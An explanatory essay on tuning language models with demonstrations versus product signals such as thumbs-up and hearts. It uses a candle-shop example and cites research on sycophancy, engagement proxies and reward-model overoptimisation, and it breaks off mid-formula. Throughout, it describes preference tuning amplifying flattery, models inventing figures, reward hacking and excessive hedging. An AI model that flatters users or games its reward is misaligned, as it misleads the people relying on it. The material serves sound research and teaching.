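# Tuning language models on product signals and on demonstrations: the difference, and the evaluation each needs

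## How demonstrations, preferences and product signals are used to tune a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token, a word or fragment of a word, that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Lambert calls this answer a completion in *Lecture 1* of his course on training such models. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for any prompt *x* the model defines a probability distribution over possible answers *y*, usually written π(*y* | *x*). The field calls π the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and a numerical reward guides what it does next.

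Developers first train a language model to predict a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Tuning then makes the answers the developer wants more likely. In demonstration tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In preference tuning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well on people's comparisons, ratings or reactions more likely. In a live product, the reactions can come from users, who press a thumbs-up or keep an edit. These reactions, when logged, are called product signals.

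This section uses one example throughout. A user writes that she is about to leave her job and put her savings into a shop that sells only candles, pastes in the business plan, and asks for an opinion. The plan is weak because, by its own figures, the rent is higher than the expected sales. The desired behaviour is what the developer would want on reflection and knowing the relevant facts. Here, that is presumably an answer that points out the problem politely. We call this the frank answer, as opposed to a flattering answer that praises her courage and suggests a name for the shop.

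### Demonstration tuning

A model that has only been pretrained may not answer a question it is given. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the textbook that goes with Lambert's course, gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which such a model may follow with more questions about capitals. Demonstration tuning, usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on prompts paired with answers worth copying.

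Someone has to write or choose the example answers used as demonstrations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI got them for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The company used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, gave them detailed instructions and had them write answers, producing a set that covered about 13,000 training prompts. Models now do much of this writing. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* reports that human-written sets of as few as 10,000 examples were state of the art soon after ChatGPT came out, but that large synthetic sets now work best on most tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's example answers as "written by humans or existing models". In all these cases, the developer chooses the target answers before training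 starts.

The loss, the number that training drives down, is the negative log-probability of the example answer, which the training code adds up token by token:

$$L_{\text{demo}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable weights, *y*ₜ for token number *t* of the example and *y*₍<ₜ₎ for the tokens before it. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one given a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Pretraining uses the same loss, but during tuning, developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to produce answers rather than users' questions.

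In the candle shop example, a contractor writes the frank answer, and training makes that wording and similar wordings more probable. The flattering answer never appears in training, but it becomes less probable because probabilities must add up to one. If the contractor had written the flattering answer, the model would have learned that one just as well, because the loss measures how closely the model matches the example, not how good the example is. Even a close match is only a rough guide to the quality of the model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained on their examples for 16 passes, although the loss on held-out examples was already getting worse after the first, because human ratings of the model's answers improved with the extra passes.

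### Preference tuning

Picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a core reason why preference data works so well. The people who pick are usually annotators, paid by a company to write or judge answers under guidelines. In the InstructGPT project, an annotator ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, each with a winner *y*_w and a loser *y*_l.

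From the pairs the developer trains a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a score *r*. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

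$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

When the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that annotators will choose each one half the time. With a gap of one point, it predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and with a gap of three points, 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the gaps fit the annotators' actual choices.

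Only the differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer to the candle prompt would change nothing, and the score doesn't show whether the best answer was good. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen answer in the data is merely better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. If both drafts flatter the candle-seller, the chosen draft will be a flattering one. The choices are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

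A live product mostly shows one answer at a time, so there is no pair, just an answer and either a reaction or silence. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, treat this as a classification problem. Let *s* be 1 if the answer got the reaction and 0 if it did not, and let *p* be the reward model's estimate of the probability that it would. The loss is binary cross-entropy:

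$$L_{\text{react}} = -\big[\, s \log p(x,y) + (1-s)\log(1-p(x,y)) \,\big]$$

The estimate *p* then serves as the score. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, anything that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the difference between their scores. It does not cancel with single reactions. Users in a cheerful conversation may give more hearts whatever the answer, and *p* will partly reflect that. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding a bonus that depends only on the prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. The worry is instead that the reward model will credit the answer for hearts that came from the mood of the conversation.

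With a scoring function in hand, the developer gives the model a prompt, lets it write answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become likelier and low-scoring ones less likely. The full objective has a second term, the KL penalty:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

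The first term is the average score of the model's current answers. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over those same answers, where π_ref is a fixed reference model, normally the model as it stood after demonstration tuning. KL is zero when the two models' distributions match, and it grows as they move apart. The coefficient β sets how large the penalty is for a given KL.

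Developers want this penalty because the reward model is a measurable proxy for the desired behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model's answers varied and close to the kind that the reward model scores accurately. Ouyang and colleagues apply it at each token to limit over-optimisation, which is training that continues after higher scores stop meaning better behaviour.

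The policy that maximises this objective has a tidy form, in which *Z*(*x*) just makes the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y)\Big)$$

To illustrate β with invented numbers, suppose that the candle prompt has only two possible answers. The reference model gives the frank answer a probability of 60% and the flattering one 40%, and the reward model scores the flattering answer one point higher. With β = 1, the optimal model gives the flattering answer 64%. With β = 0.25, it gives it 97%. If the scores are swapped, β = 1 raises the frank answer from 60% to 80%. The reward alone determines which answer becomes more likely, and the penalty limits how far the model moves.

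Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. They turn the formula above around, so that it expresses the reward through the policy: *r* = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log *Z*(*x*). Put into the Bradley-Terry gap, the awkward *Z*(*x*) term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big)$$

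Here *d*(*y*) is log(π_θ/π_ref) for the answer *y*, or how far its log-probability now stands above the value that the reference model gives it.

Each step pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down, relative to the reference model. The push is strongest when the model currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. The loss has no explicit KL term, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that π_ref still imposes the constraint implicitly. The method still needs pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

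*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on single answers, each marked desirable or undesirable. It uses the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's idea that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. With *r* = log(π_θ/π_ref), the loss is λ_D[1 − σ(β(*r* − *z*₀))] for a desirable answer and λ_U[1 − σ(β(*z*₀ − *r*))] for an undesirable one. The reference point *z*₀ estimates how far the model has drifted from π_ref overall, so a desirable answer counts as a gain only if its probability has risen by more than the general drift.

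This suits thumbs ratings, because a user who presses thumbs-down on one answer has not seen another. It also copes with unbalanced data. If there are ten undesirable answers for every desirable one, the developer can compensate by raising λ_D, the weight on desirable answers, to between 10 and 15. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples when tuning a model of 7 billion parameters and still beat DPO. However, they used research datasets, most of which they had converted from comparisons, rather than thumbs ratings from a live product.

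### Product signals, users and annotators

Han and colleagues list several signals available in a chatbot's logs: thumbs, hearts, whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of the next message, and whether the user comes back the next day. Chat and editing products can also log requests for a new answer, copying, and whether the user keeps an edit. None of these events directly shows what a developer would like to conclude from it.

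| Signal | What the log records | What the developer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The user pressed a button under one answer | The answer was good or bad |
| Heart | The user attached a heart emoji to one answer | The answer pleased the user |
| Regenerate | The user asked for another answer to the same prompt | The first answer fell short |
| Copy | The user copied text from the answer | The text was useful |
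| Accepted edit | The user kept a change that the model proposed | The change was right |
| Continued chat | The user sent another message | The conversation was worth continuing |
| Sentiment of the next message | The wording of the user's reply | The previous answer satisfied, or did not |
| Return next day | The same account was active again | The product is worth coming back to |

Thumbs and hearts are explicit signals because the user means to react, though Han and colleagues count the heart as implicit. The other signals are by-products of using the software, and most have more than one possible explanation. The candle-seller may regenerate an answer because she disliked it or because she wants a second one to compare. She may send another message because the first answer helped or because it left out what she had asked for.

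Signals also differ in how closely they can be tied to a particular answer. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to one message, but a user's return the next day could be due to anything that happened the day before, including things outside the product. Han and colleagues warn that signals as slow as retention can be much harder to model. The lack of a reaction is also ambiguous. Han and colleagues' classifier labels every answer without a heart as 0, whether the user liked it but didn't bother to react or was annoyed by it.

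Users and annotators judge responses under different conditions. The InstructGPT annotators worked from instructions, could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Users have no guidelines and react for their own reasons, but they know what they meant. Ouyang and colleagues concede that their annotators may have misread the intent of prompts they did not write. Han and colleagues go further and argue that annotators' judgements may not reflect what everyday users care about. An annotator reading the candle plan has no savings or pride at stake, which probably makes the frank answer easier to prefer. The user wants the plan to be good, but she knows whether she has already signed the lease, and the annotator cannot.

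Who judges the answers is a separate matter from the form the judgement takes. Users can provide comparison data, as when ChatGPT showed Lambert two answers and asked which he preferred, on a screen he reproduces. He also passes on a question inspired by John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interest. An annotation project can have different people write the prompts and judge the answers, but with product signals the judge is almost always the person who wrote the prompt.

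### The order of the stages

Deployed systems usually apply demonstration tuning first and preference tuning second. InstructGPT used this order, and OpenAI described the same order for ChatGPT's updates in 2025. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how the recipe has grown since InstructGPT. Meta's Llama 3 of 2024 went through six rounds. In each round, Meta filtered sampled answers with a reward model, used the remaining answers for demonstration tuning, and then applied DPO. Starting with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, the emphasis shifted to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem. In 2026, several laboratories train specialist models and merge them into one. No program can check an opinion on a candle shop, so the reward for prompts like that still has to come from a person's judgement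 or a model of it.

Not every model is trained on demonstrations first. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a precursor of R1, by reinforcement learning alone. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that models with 13 and 30 billion parameters could skip the demonstration stage and go straight to KTO without much loss, whereas models that went straight to DPO tended to ramble and make up whole conversations. When demonstrations do come first, they keep some influence on the final model, because the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from the model trained on them.

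Preference data works best when it is on-policy, meaning that the answers being judged come from the model version being trained or, in Lambert's looser usage, from a closely related model. A live product supplies such data cheaply as long as its users are using the version being trained. After an update, the reactions already collected are to answers that the new model may no longer give.

Developers check whether a tuning step helped by comparing the new version with a baseline, the frozen model from before the step. Ouyang and colleagues used their largest demonstration-tuned model as the baseline and counted how often annotators preferred another model's answer to the baseline's. Companies with a live product can also run an A/B test, where they randomly assign users to the old or the new version and compare what the two groups do. OpenAI says it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback,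 preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns in such tests. These are also product signals, so a developer can use clicks on the same button as the reward in training and then as evidence that the training worked.

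## Why a user's reaction is further from the desired behaviour than a demonstration

The frank answer to the candle-seller can enter training as a demonstration written by a contractor, or as a model's response that a user gave a thumbs-up. If the contractor did the job well, the demonstration is an example of the desired behaviour. The thumbs-up records a user's reaction to the behaviour, so the developer has to hope that users press it when the model behaves as desired.

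Tuning a language model on users' reactions involves several steps, and each adds its own kind of error. An answer makes an impression, which may lead the user to react, and the software logs any reaction. A reward model learns to predict these reactions, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

### From the answer to the score

The user reacts soon after reading, before she has reflected, and with only the facts she has. Praise for her courage is pleasant to read, so the flattering answer has an advantage unrelated to the plan. If the model made up the growth rate it quotes for the candle market, she can't tell, because a made-up number looks just like a real one. The harm from bad advice also comes late. The shop might close fourteen months after it opens, but she gave the thumbs-up when she read the answer, and nobody goes back to change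 it.

The user then has to bother to press the button. Han and colleagues report that about one message in a thousand gets a heart in Meta's chatbot. When reactions are that rare, differences in who reacts can matter as much as differences in who is satisfied. In an invented example, a thousand users get the frank answer and 700 find it good, but sober advice about money rarely moves people to react, so only 1% of the 700 press thumbs-up, which gives seven. Another thousand get the flattering answer. Only 500 find it good, but 3% of them press, which gives fifteen. The flattering answer therefore gets about twice as many thumbs-up, and more data would not help, because a million users would give the same ratio.

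The log is probably the most reliable part of the chain, but it records only one button press for a whole answer. If the candle-seller liked the table of monthly costs and skipped the rest, her thumbs-up counts equally for the table, the praise and the made-up growth rate.

The reward model may then attribute hearts to the answer when they came from the mood of the conversation, an error called confounding. Hearts in Meta's data cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Warm wording is presumably common in these conversations, so a reward model may also score it highly in an answer about rent. Errors from earlier links also affect the reward model. Han and colleagues found that theirs was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, since users rarely react well to a refusal.

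### What training does with the errors

Contractors make many mistakes too, so errors in the data alone are not a reason to prefer demonstrations. How those errors affect each kind of training matters more.

Demonstration tuning tends to reproduce flattering answers at about the rate they occur in the examples. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes supervised training as minimising the KL divergence between the model and the distribution of the training examples. If 5% of the example answers to business-plan prompts are flattering, a model that matches the examples will flatter about 5% of the time. The loss gives a flattering example no more weight than a frank one. The 5% is only approximate. If one careless contractor wrote all the flattering answers for one kind of business, the model may learn to flatter those owners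 much more often and everyone else hardly at all. Always picking the most likely token, instead of sampling from the model's probabilities, also changes the rate.

Preference tuning is meant to change the rate. As the previous section showed, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective gives each answer a new share proportional to its old share times exp(*r*/β). As a made-up example, suppose that 90% of the starting model's answers to the candle prompt are frank and 10% are flattering. A frank answer has a 0.60 chance of a thumbs-up, and a flattering one has a 0.70 chance. The reward *r* is that chance, which the reward model predicts perfectly.

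| β | Odds of flattery multiplied by | Flattering answers | Average chance of a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | – | 10% | 0.610 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 11% | 0.611 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.645 |
| 0.02 | 148 | 94% | 0.694 |

The third row comes from dividing the gap of 0.10 by β = 0.05, which gives 2, and taking exp(2), about 7.4. The odds of flattery rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9, a probability of 45%. With β = 0.02 the exponent is 5, and the probability rises to about 94%. The thumbs-up rate then climbs from 61% to 69%, close to the highest value these two answers allow, so someone watching only that rate would think the tuning had worked. A better reward model would make no difference, because this one already predicts thumbs-up without error, and users do press the button more often for flattery.

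Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference tuning with a reward model.) Let *g*(*x*, *y*) be any measure of a fault in an answer, such as 1 if it endorses a user's false belief and 0 if it does not. With β as the weight of the penalty, their result is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

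The left side is how much more often the fault occurs after tuning. The numerator on the right is a covariance. It is positive, and the fault grows, exactly when the starting model's faulty answers have a higher average weight exp(*r*/β) than its other answers. Faults that users do not reward therefore do not grow, however many there are.

Because of the exponential, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others, as Shapira and colleagues point out. In a modified version of the illustration, nine in ten flattering answers are clumsy and have a 0.55 chance of a thumbs-up, while the tenth is charming and has a 0.75 chance. Flattering answers now average 0.57, below the 0.60 of the frank ones, so a developer who compared the averages would conclude that users prefer frankness. Tuning with β = 1 does reduce flattery, to just under 10%, but tuning with β = 0.05 raises it to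 21%, and with β = 0.02 to 95%, nearly all of it charming.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In the changed illustration, a higher score goes with frankness on average among the old model's answers, but the relation fails under strong optimisation. Experiments with real reward models have since found this kind of turning point. The original illustration is simpler and arguably worse, since a higher thumbs-up rate went with less frankness from the start.

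This can also happen without reinforcement learning, when a developer draws several answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. If flattering answers always score highest, the method returns one whenever at least one is drawn. If 10% of the model's answers are flattering to begin with, that happens 34% of the time with four draws and 81% with sixteen.

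These figures all describe an ideal optimum, and a real training run may stop well short of 94%. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical algorithms only approximate the objective, and Shapira and colleagues give the same warning about their own theorems. They also tested the direction of the effect, which is easier to check than its size. They took factual questions with known answers, added a user's wrong guess to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N made the model more sycophantic as N grew. On the remaining majority, where the reward favoured the correction, it made the model less sycophantic.

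### What people prefer and what they would endorse

The illustration assumes that users reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments that tested something close to this with 2,405 participants. All three were about quarrels between people.

The study first measured how often 11 widely used models take the user's side. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of which the community had decided against the poster. On average, the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases. The Decoder describes one exchange in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable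 and the lack of bins unfortunate.

In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight rounds with a model set up to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

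People who got the sycophantic version rated the answers 9–15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to come back. They were also more convinced that they were in the right, by 25% in the live conversations and by 43% and 62% in the imagined ones. Their willingness to apologise or repair things was 10% lower in the live conversations and 21% and 28% lower in the imagined ones. A developer who used either the ratings or the stated wish to return as a reward would have trained the model towards the version that left people less willing to make up.

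The researchers collected ratings on a scale, not clicks in a product, so the results support the direction of the gap in the illustration but not its size of ten points. They measured harm by the intentions that participants reported right after reading, and the effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment. The experiments had no neutral version for comparison because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Nobody asked the participants whether, on reflection, they would want a model that takes their side. It is a fairly natural inference that they would not, but the study didn't test it.

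Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) came closer to asking that question in a study of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They distinguish revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by the predicted chance of actions such as replying, reposting and lingering. Participants then saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

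In the preprint by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), people wanted the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly more than the most recent ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they wanted the algorithm's choices less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those choices were a good deal angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a passable proxy for what people wanted for most tweets but a bad one for political tweets, a difference not visible in the overall average.

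The algorithm could only rank tweets that people had already posted. A language model that users reward for outrage or flattery can write as much of it as they like, which probably makes the problem worse. Asking people what they want has problems too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by stated preference, the result was less angry and less partisan. This was almost entirely because the new ranking dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A stated preference is closer to considered judgement than a click is, but it can still be quite different from what a developer would want.

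### Demonstrations are proxies too

A contractor's answer also differs somewhat from what the developer wants. The contractor has to interpret the developer's guidelines, and the quality of the answer depends on how much the contractor knows about retail leases. Preference tuning depends less on this knowledge, because judging an answer is easier than writing one.

A model can also imitate the wrong part of a good example. Suppose the contractor knows the rents in the user's town and correctly writes that hers is well above the local average. If the model doesn't know those rents, it can't learn from this example how they compare, but it can learn to state local averages confidently without knowing them. This can happen even when the demonstration is exactly what the developer wanted, because the text doesn't include the knowledge the contractor relied on.

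A demonstration is at best an example of the desired output, so on this point the two kinds of data differ in degree. They differ more in how well the developer can check the target before training. Korbak and colleagues describe both kinds of tuning as moving a model towards a target distribution. For demonstration tuning, the target is the set of examples, and anyone can count the flattering answers in it before training. For preference tuning, the target is the old model reweighted by exp(*r*/β), and nobody has read a sample from it when training begins. The developer can read the logs, but those answers come from the old model, which flattered 10% of the time, because the tuned model, which flatters 94% of the time, hasn't produced any yet.

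### Whether users or annotators judge better

The comparison so far has been with demonstrations, but much preference tuning uses annotators' choices, which also pass through a reward model. Meta's researchers have a point when they complain that annotators may not speak for ordinary users. Korbak and colleagues note that most studies had recruited annotators only from the United States, or from there and Southeast Asia. In the figures they collect, annotators agreed with the researchers running the project 77% of the time in one case and 63% in another. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so 63% suggests that guidelines convey the developer's wishes rather imperfectly.

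Users can also check some things that annotators cannot. A user who asked for a fix to her program can run it and see whether the error is gone, while an annotator may not have the rest of her code.

However, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models will be more sycophantic when people judge the answers to their own prompts, as they do with most product signals, than when someone else judges them. A person who writes a prompt with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that agrees with it, while another judge may not share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture.

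Even if they are right, using independent judges is unlikely to solve the problem completely. A judge may prefer a supportive answer out of kindness, without believing the user's account. Shapira and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people favour answers that match the user's views, even after allowing for truthfulness. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated flattering replies higher even when the quarrels were imagined and not their own, though the instructions asked them to take the user's place.

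It seems more useful to ask who has the facts needed to judge an answer. The user knows whether the model understood the request. An annotator can be paid to take the time to look up a growth rate and catch one that the model made up. Neither knows, when judging the answer, whether the candle shop will survive.

### Signals that lie nearer the goal

Product signals also differ in how well they match users' values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values and compared these with the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the posts that the feed algorithm promoted correlated negatively with their values, at −0.15. Likes and reposts had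 correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, depending on the signal and the user's party. Replies had almost none, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, presumably because people often reply to argue. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

The explanation is tentative because the engagement data covered only 961 events from 149 people, and the researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. But it suggests that developers can get considerably better or worse results depending on which reaction they train on.

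Code offers some of the best candidates for a useful product signal. If a function that the model wrote is still in use a month later, it has probably run many times, and colleagues may have read it. Facts about the function that nobody could see on the first day may have emerged by then. This is partly why Cursor trains its coding models on real users' reactions to their work. The signal is still imperfect, because old code can also remain in use when people are afraid to change it.

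A later signal, such as a user's return the next day, may be no closer to the goal than a thumbs-up. In the experiments on quarrels, flattery raised people's wish to come back as well as their ratings. Code that works for a month is informative because it had to perform tasks it could have failed.

### When the extra step matters

If users react better to the answers that the developer wants, the extra step does little harm, and optimising for reactions can work better than imitating demonstrations. If we swap the two chances in the original illustration, so that they are 0.70 for frank answers and 0.60 for flattering ones, tuning with β = 0.05 cuts flattery from 10% to 1.5%. Training on the demonstration set, in which 5% of the answers are flattering, would have left flattery at about 5%.

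If users react better to wrong answers, the effect on the tuned model depends on how large the gap in thumbs-up rate is relative to β. At the optimum, the odds of a wrong answer double when the gap equals β times the natural logarithm of 2, which is 3.5 percentage points for β = 0.05 and 1.4 for β = 0.02. Most people would call two kinds of answer equally popular if one scored 60% and the other 61.4%, but at the lower β that gap is enough to double the odds of the second.

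The effect also depends on how common the fault is in the starting model. If only one answer in a thousand is flattering, the same gap of 0.10 raises flattery to 0.7% with β = 0.05 and to 13% with β = 0.02. From a 10% start, it raises flattery to 45% and 94%. This is a reason to train the model on good demonstrations first, as developers usually do. The protection weakens as β shrinks. As β approaches zero, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers that the starting model could produce, however rarely.

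A developer who knows which fault to expect can correct the score. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that keeps agreement with false beliefs from increasing, which is in effect a penalty on such answers just large enough to cancel their advantage. In the illustration, it would subtract 0.10 from the score of every flattering answer and leave flattery at 10%. The correction requires a reliable way to detect flattery during training, and training may produce flattery that the detector misses. It also doesn't address faults that nobody anticipated.

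For some requests, a good response is mostly one the user likes. If the candle-seller asks for a name for her shop and likes the one she gets, the developer has little reason to overrule her. The developer learns much less from her reaction to an opinion on the business plan, because she would need to know how the first year of trading goes to judge whether the opinion was right.

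## Experiments that compare the two kinds of tuning

The calculations so far describe ideal optima and use invented approval rates. Researchers have also trained real models in both ways, or measured a model before and after preference tuning. Some results favour demonstrations, but the first large comparison clearly favoured preference tuning.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of a demonstration-tuned model of the same size about 73% of the time. A second group of annotators, who had produced none of the training data, ranked the models similarly, so InstructGPT had probably learned more than the particular preferences of the first group.

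Preference tuning also made answers more truthful. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that invite answers based on common myths. The demonstration-tuned model gave an answer that was both true and informative 27% of the time, and a preference-tuned model 75%, as judged by classifiers built for the test. The gap was much smaller, 26% against 38%, when the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. Still, the annotators seem to have favoured true answers often enough to make the model more truthful.

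Several other abilities got worse. The table shows scores for 175-billion-parameter models given no solved examples in the prompt. F1 and BLEU measure overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | GPT-3, before tuning | Demonstrations only | With preference tuning | With preference tuning and pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
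| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation (accuracy) | 78.1% | 75.3% | 74.3% | 80.7% |

Mixing pretraining text into the preference tuning, as in the last column, reversed much of the drop in scores, but a stronger KL penalty did not. In tests on a smaller model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient β to 2, a hundred times its normal value, and used the original GPT-3 as the reference model, but the scores still did not fully recover. Human ratings were best with β at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

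InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they instructed annotators to reward humility about what one knows. By this account, the annotators rewarded hedging, the reward model learned to score it highly, and the language model learned to hedge.

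### Forgetting under the two methods

Losing earlier abilities during tuning is usually called forgetting, and the table shows it under both methods. On DROP, without solved examples in the prompt, the model tuned only on demonstrations had already lost about 12 points, and the preference-tuned model was less than 3 points lower. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the demonstration-tuned model scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3, while the preference-tuned model scored 27.8. Some of the demonstration-tuned model's apparent loss may therefore have been a change in how it answered rather than a loss of ability.

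On these figures, preference tuning causes more forgetting. But *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) argues that online reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on answers it has just produced, causes less forgetting than supervised tuning. A plausible reason is that if the model already has several ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning will tend to strengthen the ones it uses most, which may need only small changes. A demonstration can be text that the model would almost never have written, and making it likely may take larger changes that also affect unrelated abilities.

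The InstructGPT table is a poor test of this claim. The preference-tuned models started from a model trained with two passes through the demonstrations and some pretraining text, whereas the demonstration-only model had sixteen passes and no pretraining text. The preference-tuned models had been through both kinds of tuning from a different starting point, so the difference between the columns doesn't show what preference tuning alone changed. A fairer test would compare how much two models forget once they have learned the same new task equally well.

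A developer who tunes only on demonstrations therefore also has to test the model's old abilities before and after tuning. But low forgetting doesn't show whether the reward was right. A model tuned on users' heart reactions could remain just as good at French and still flatter a user who sells candles.

Preference tuning searches for answers that raise a score, so it can also fail in ways that demonstration tuning largely avoids. The score can keep rising while the answers get worse, and the model can learn to make errors that the judges miss.

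### Where a higher score stops helping

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can trust a learned score. Asking people to judge answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

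They plotted the gold score against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned model and the starting model:

$$d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

For small changes, KL grows roughly with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. With the starting model's average score set to zero, these curves fitted the gold score:

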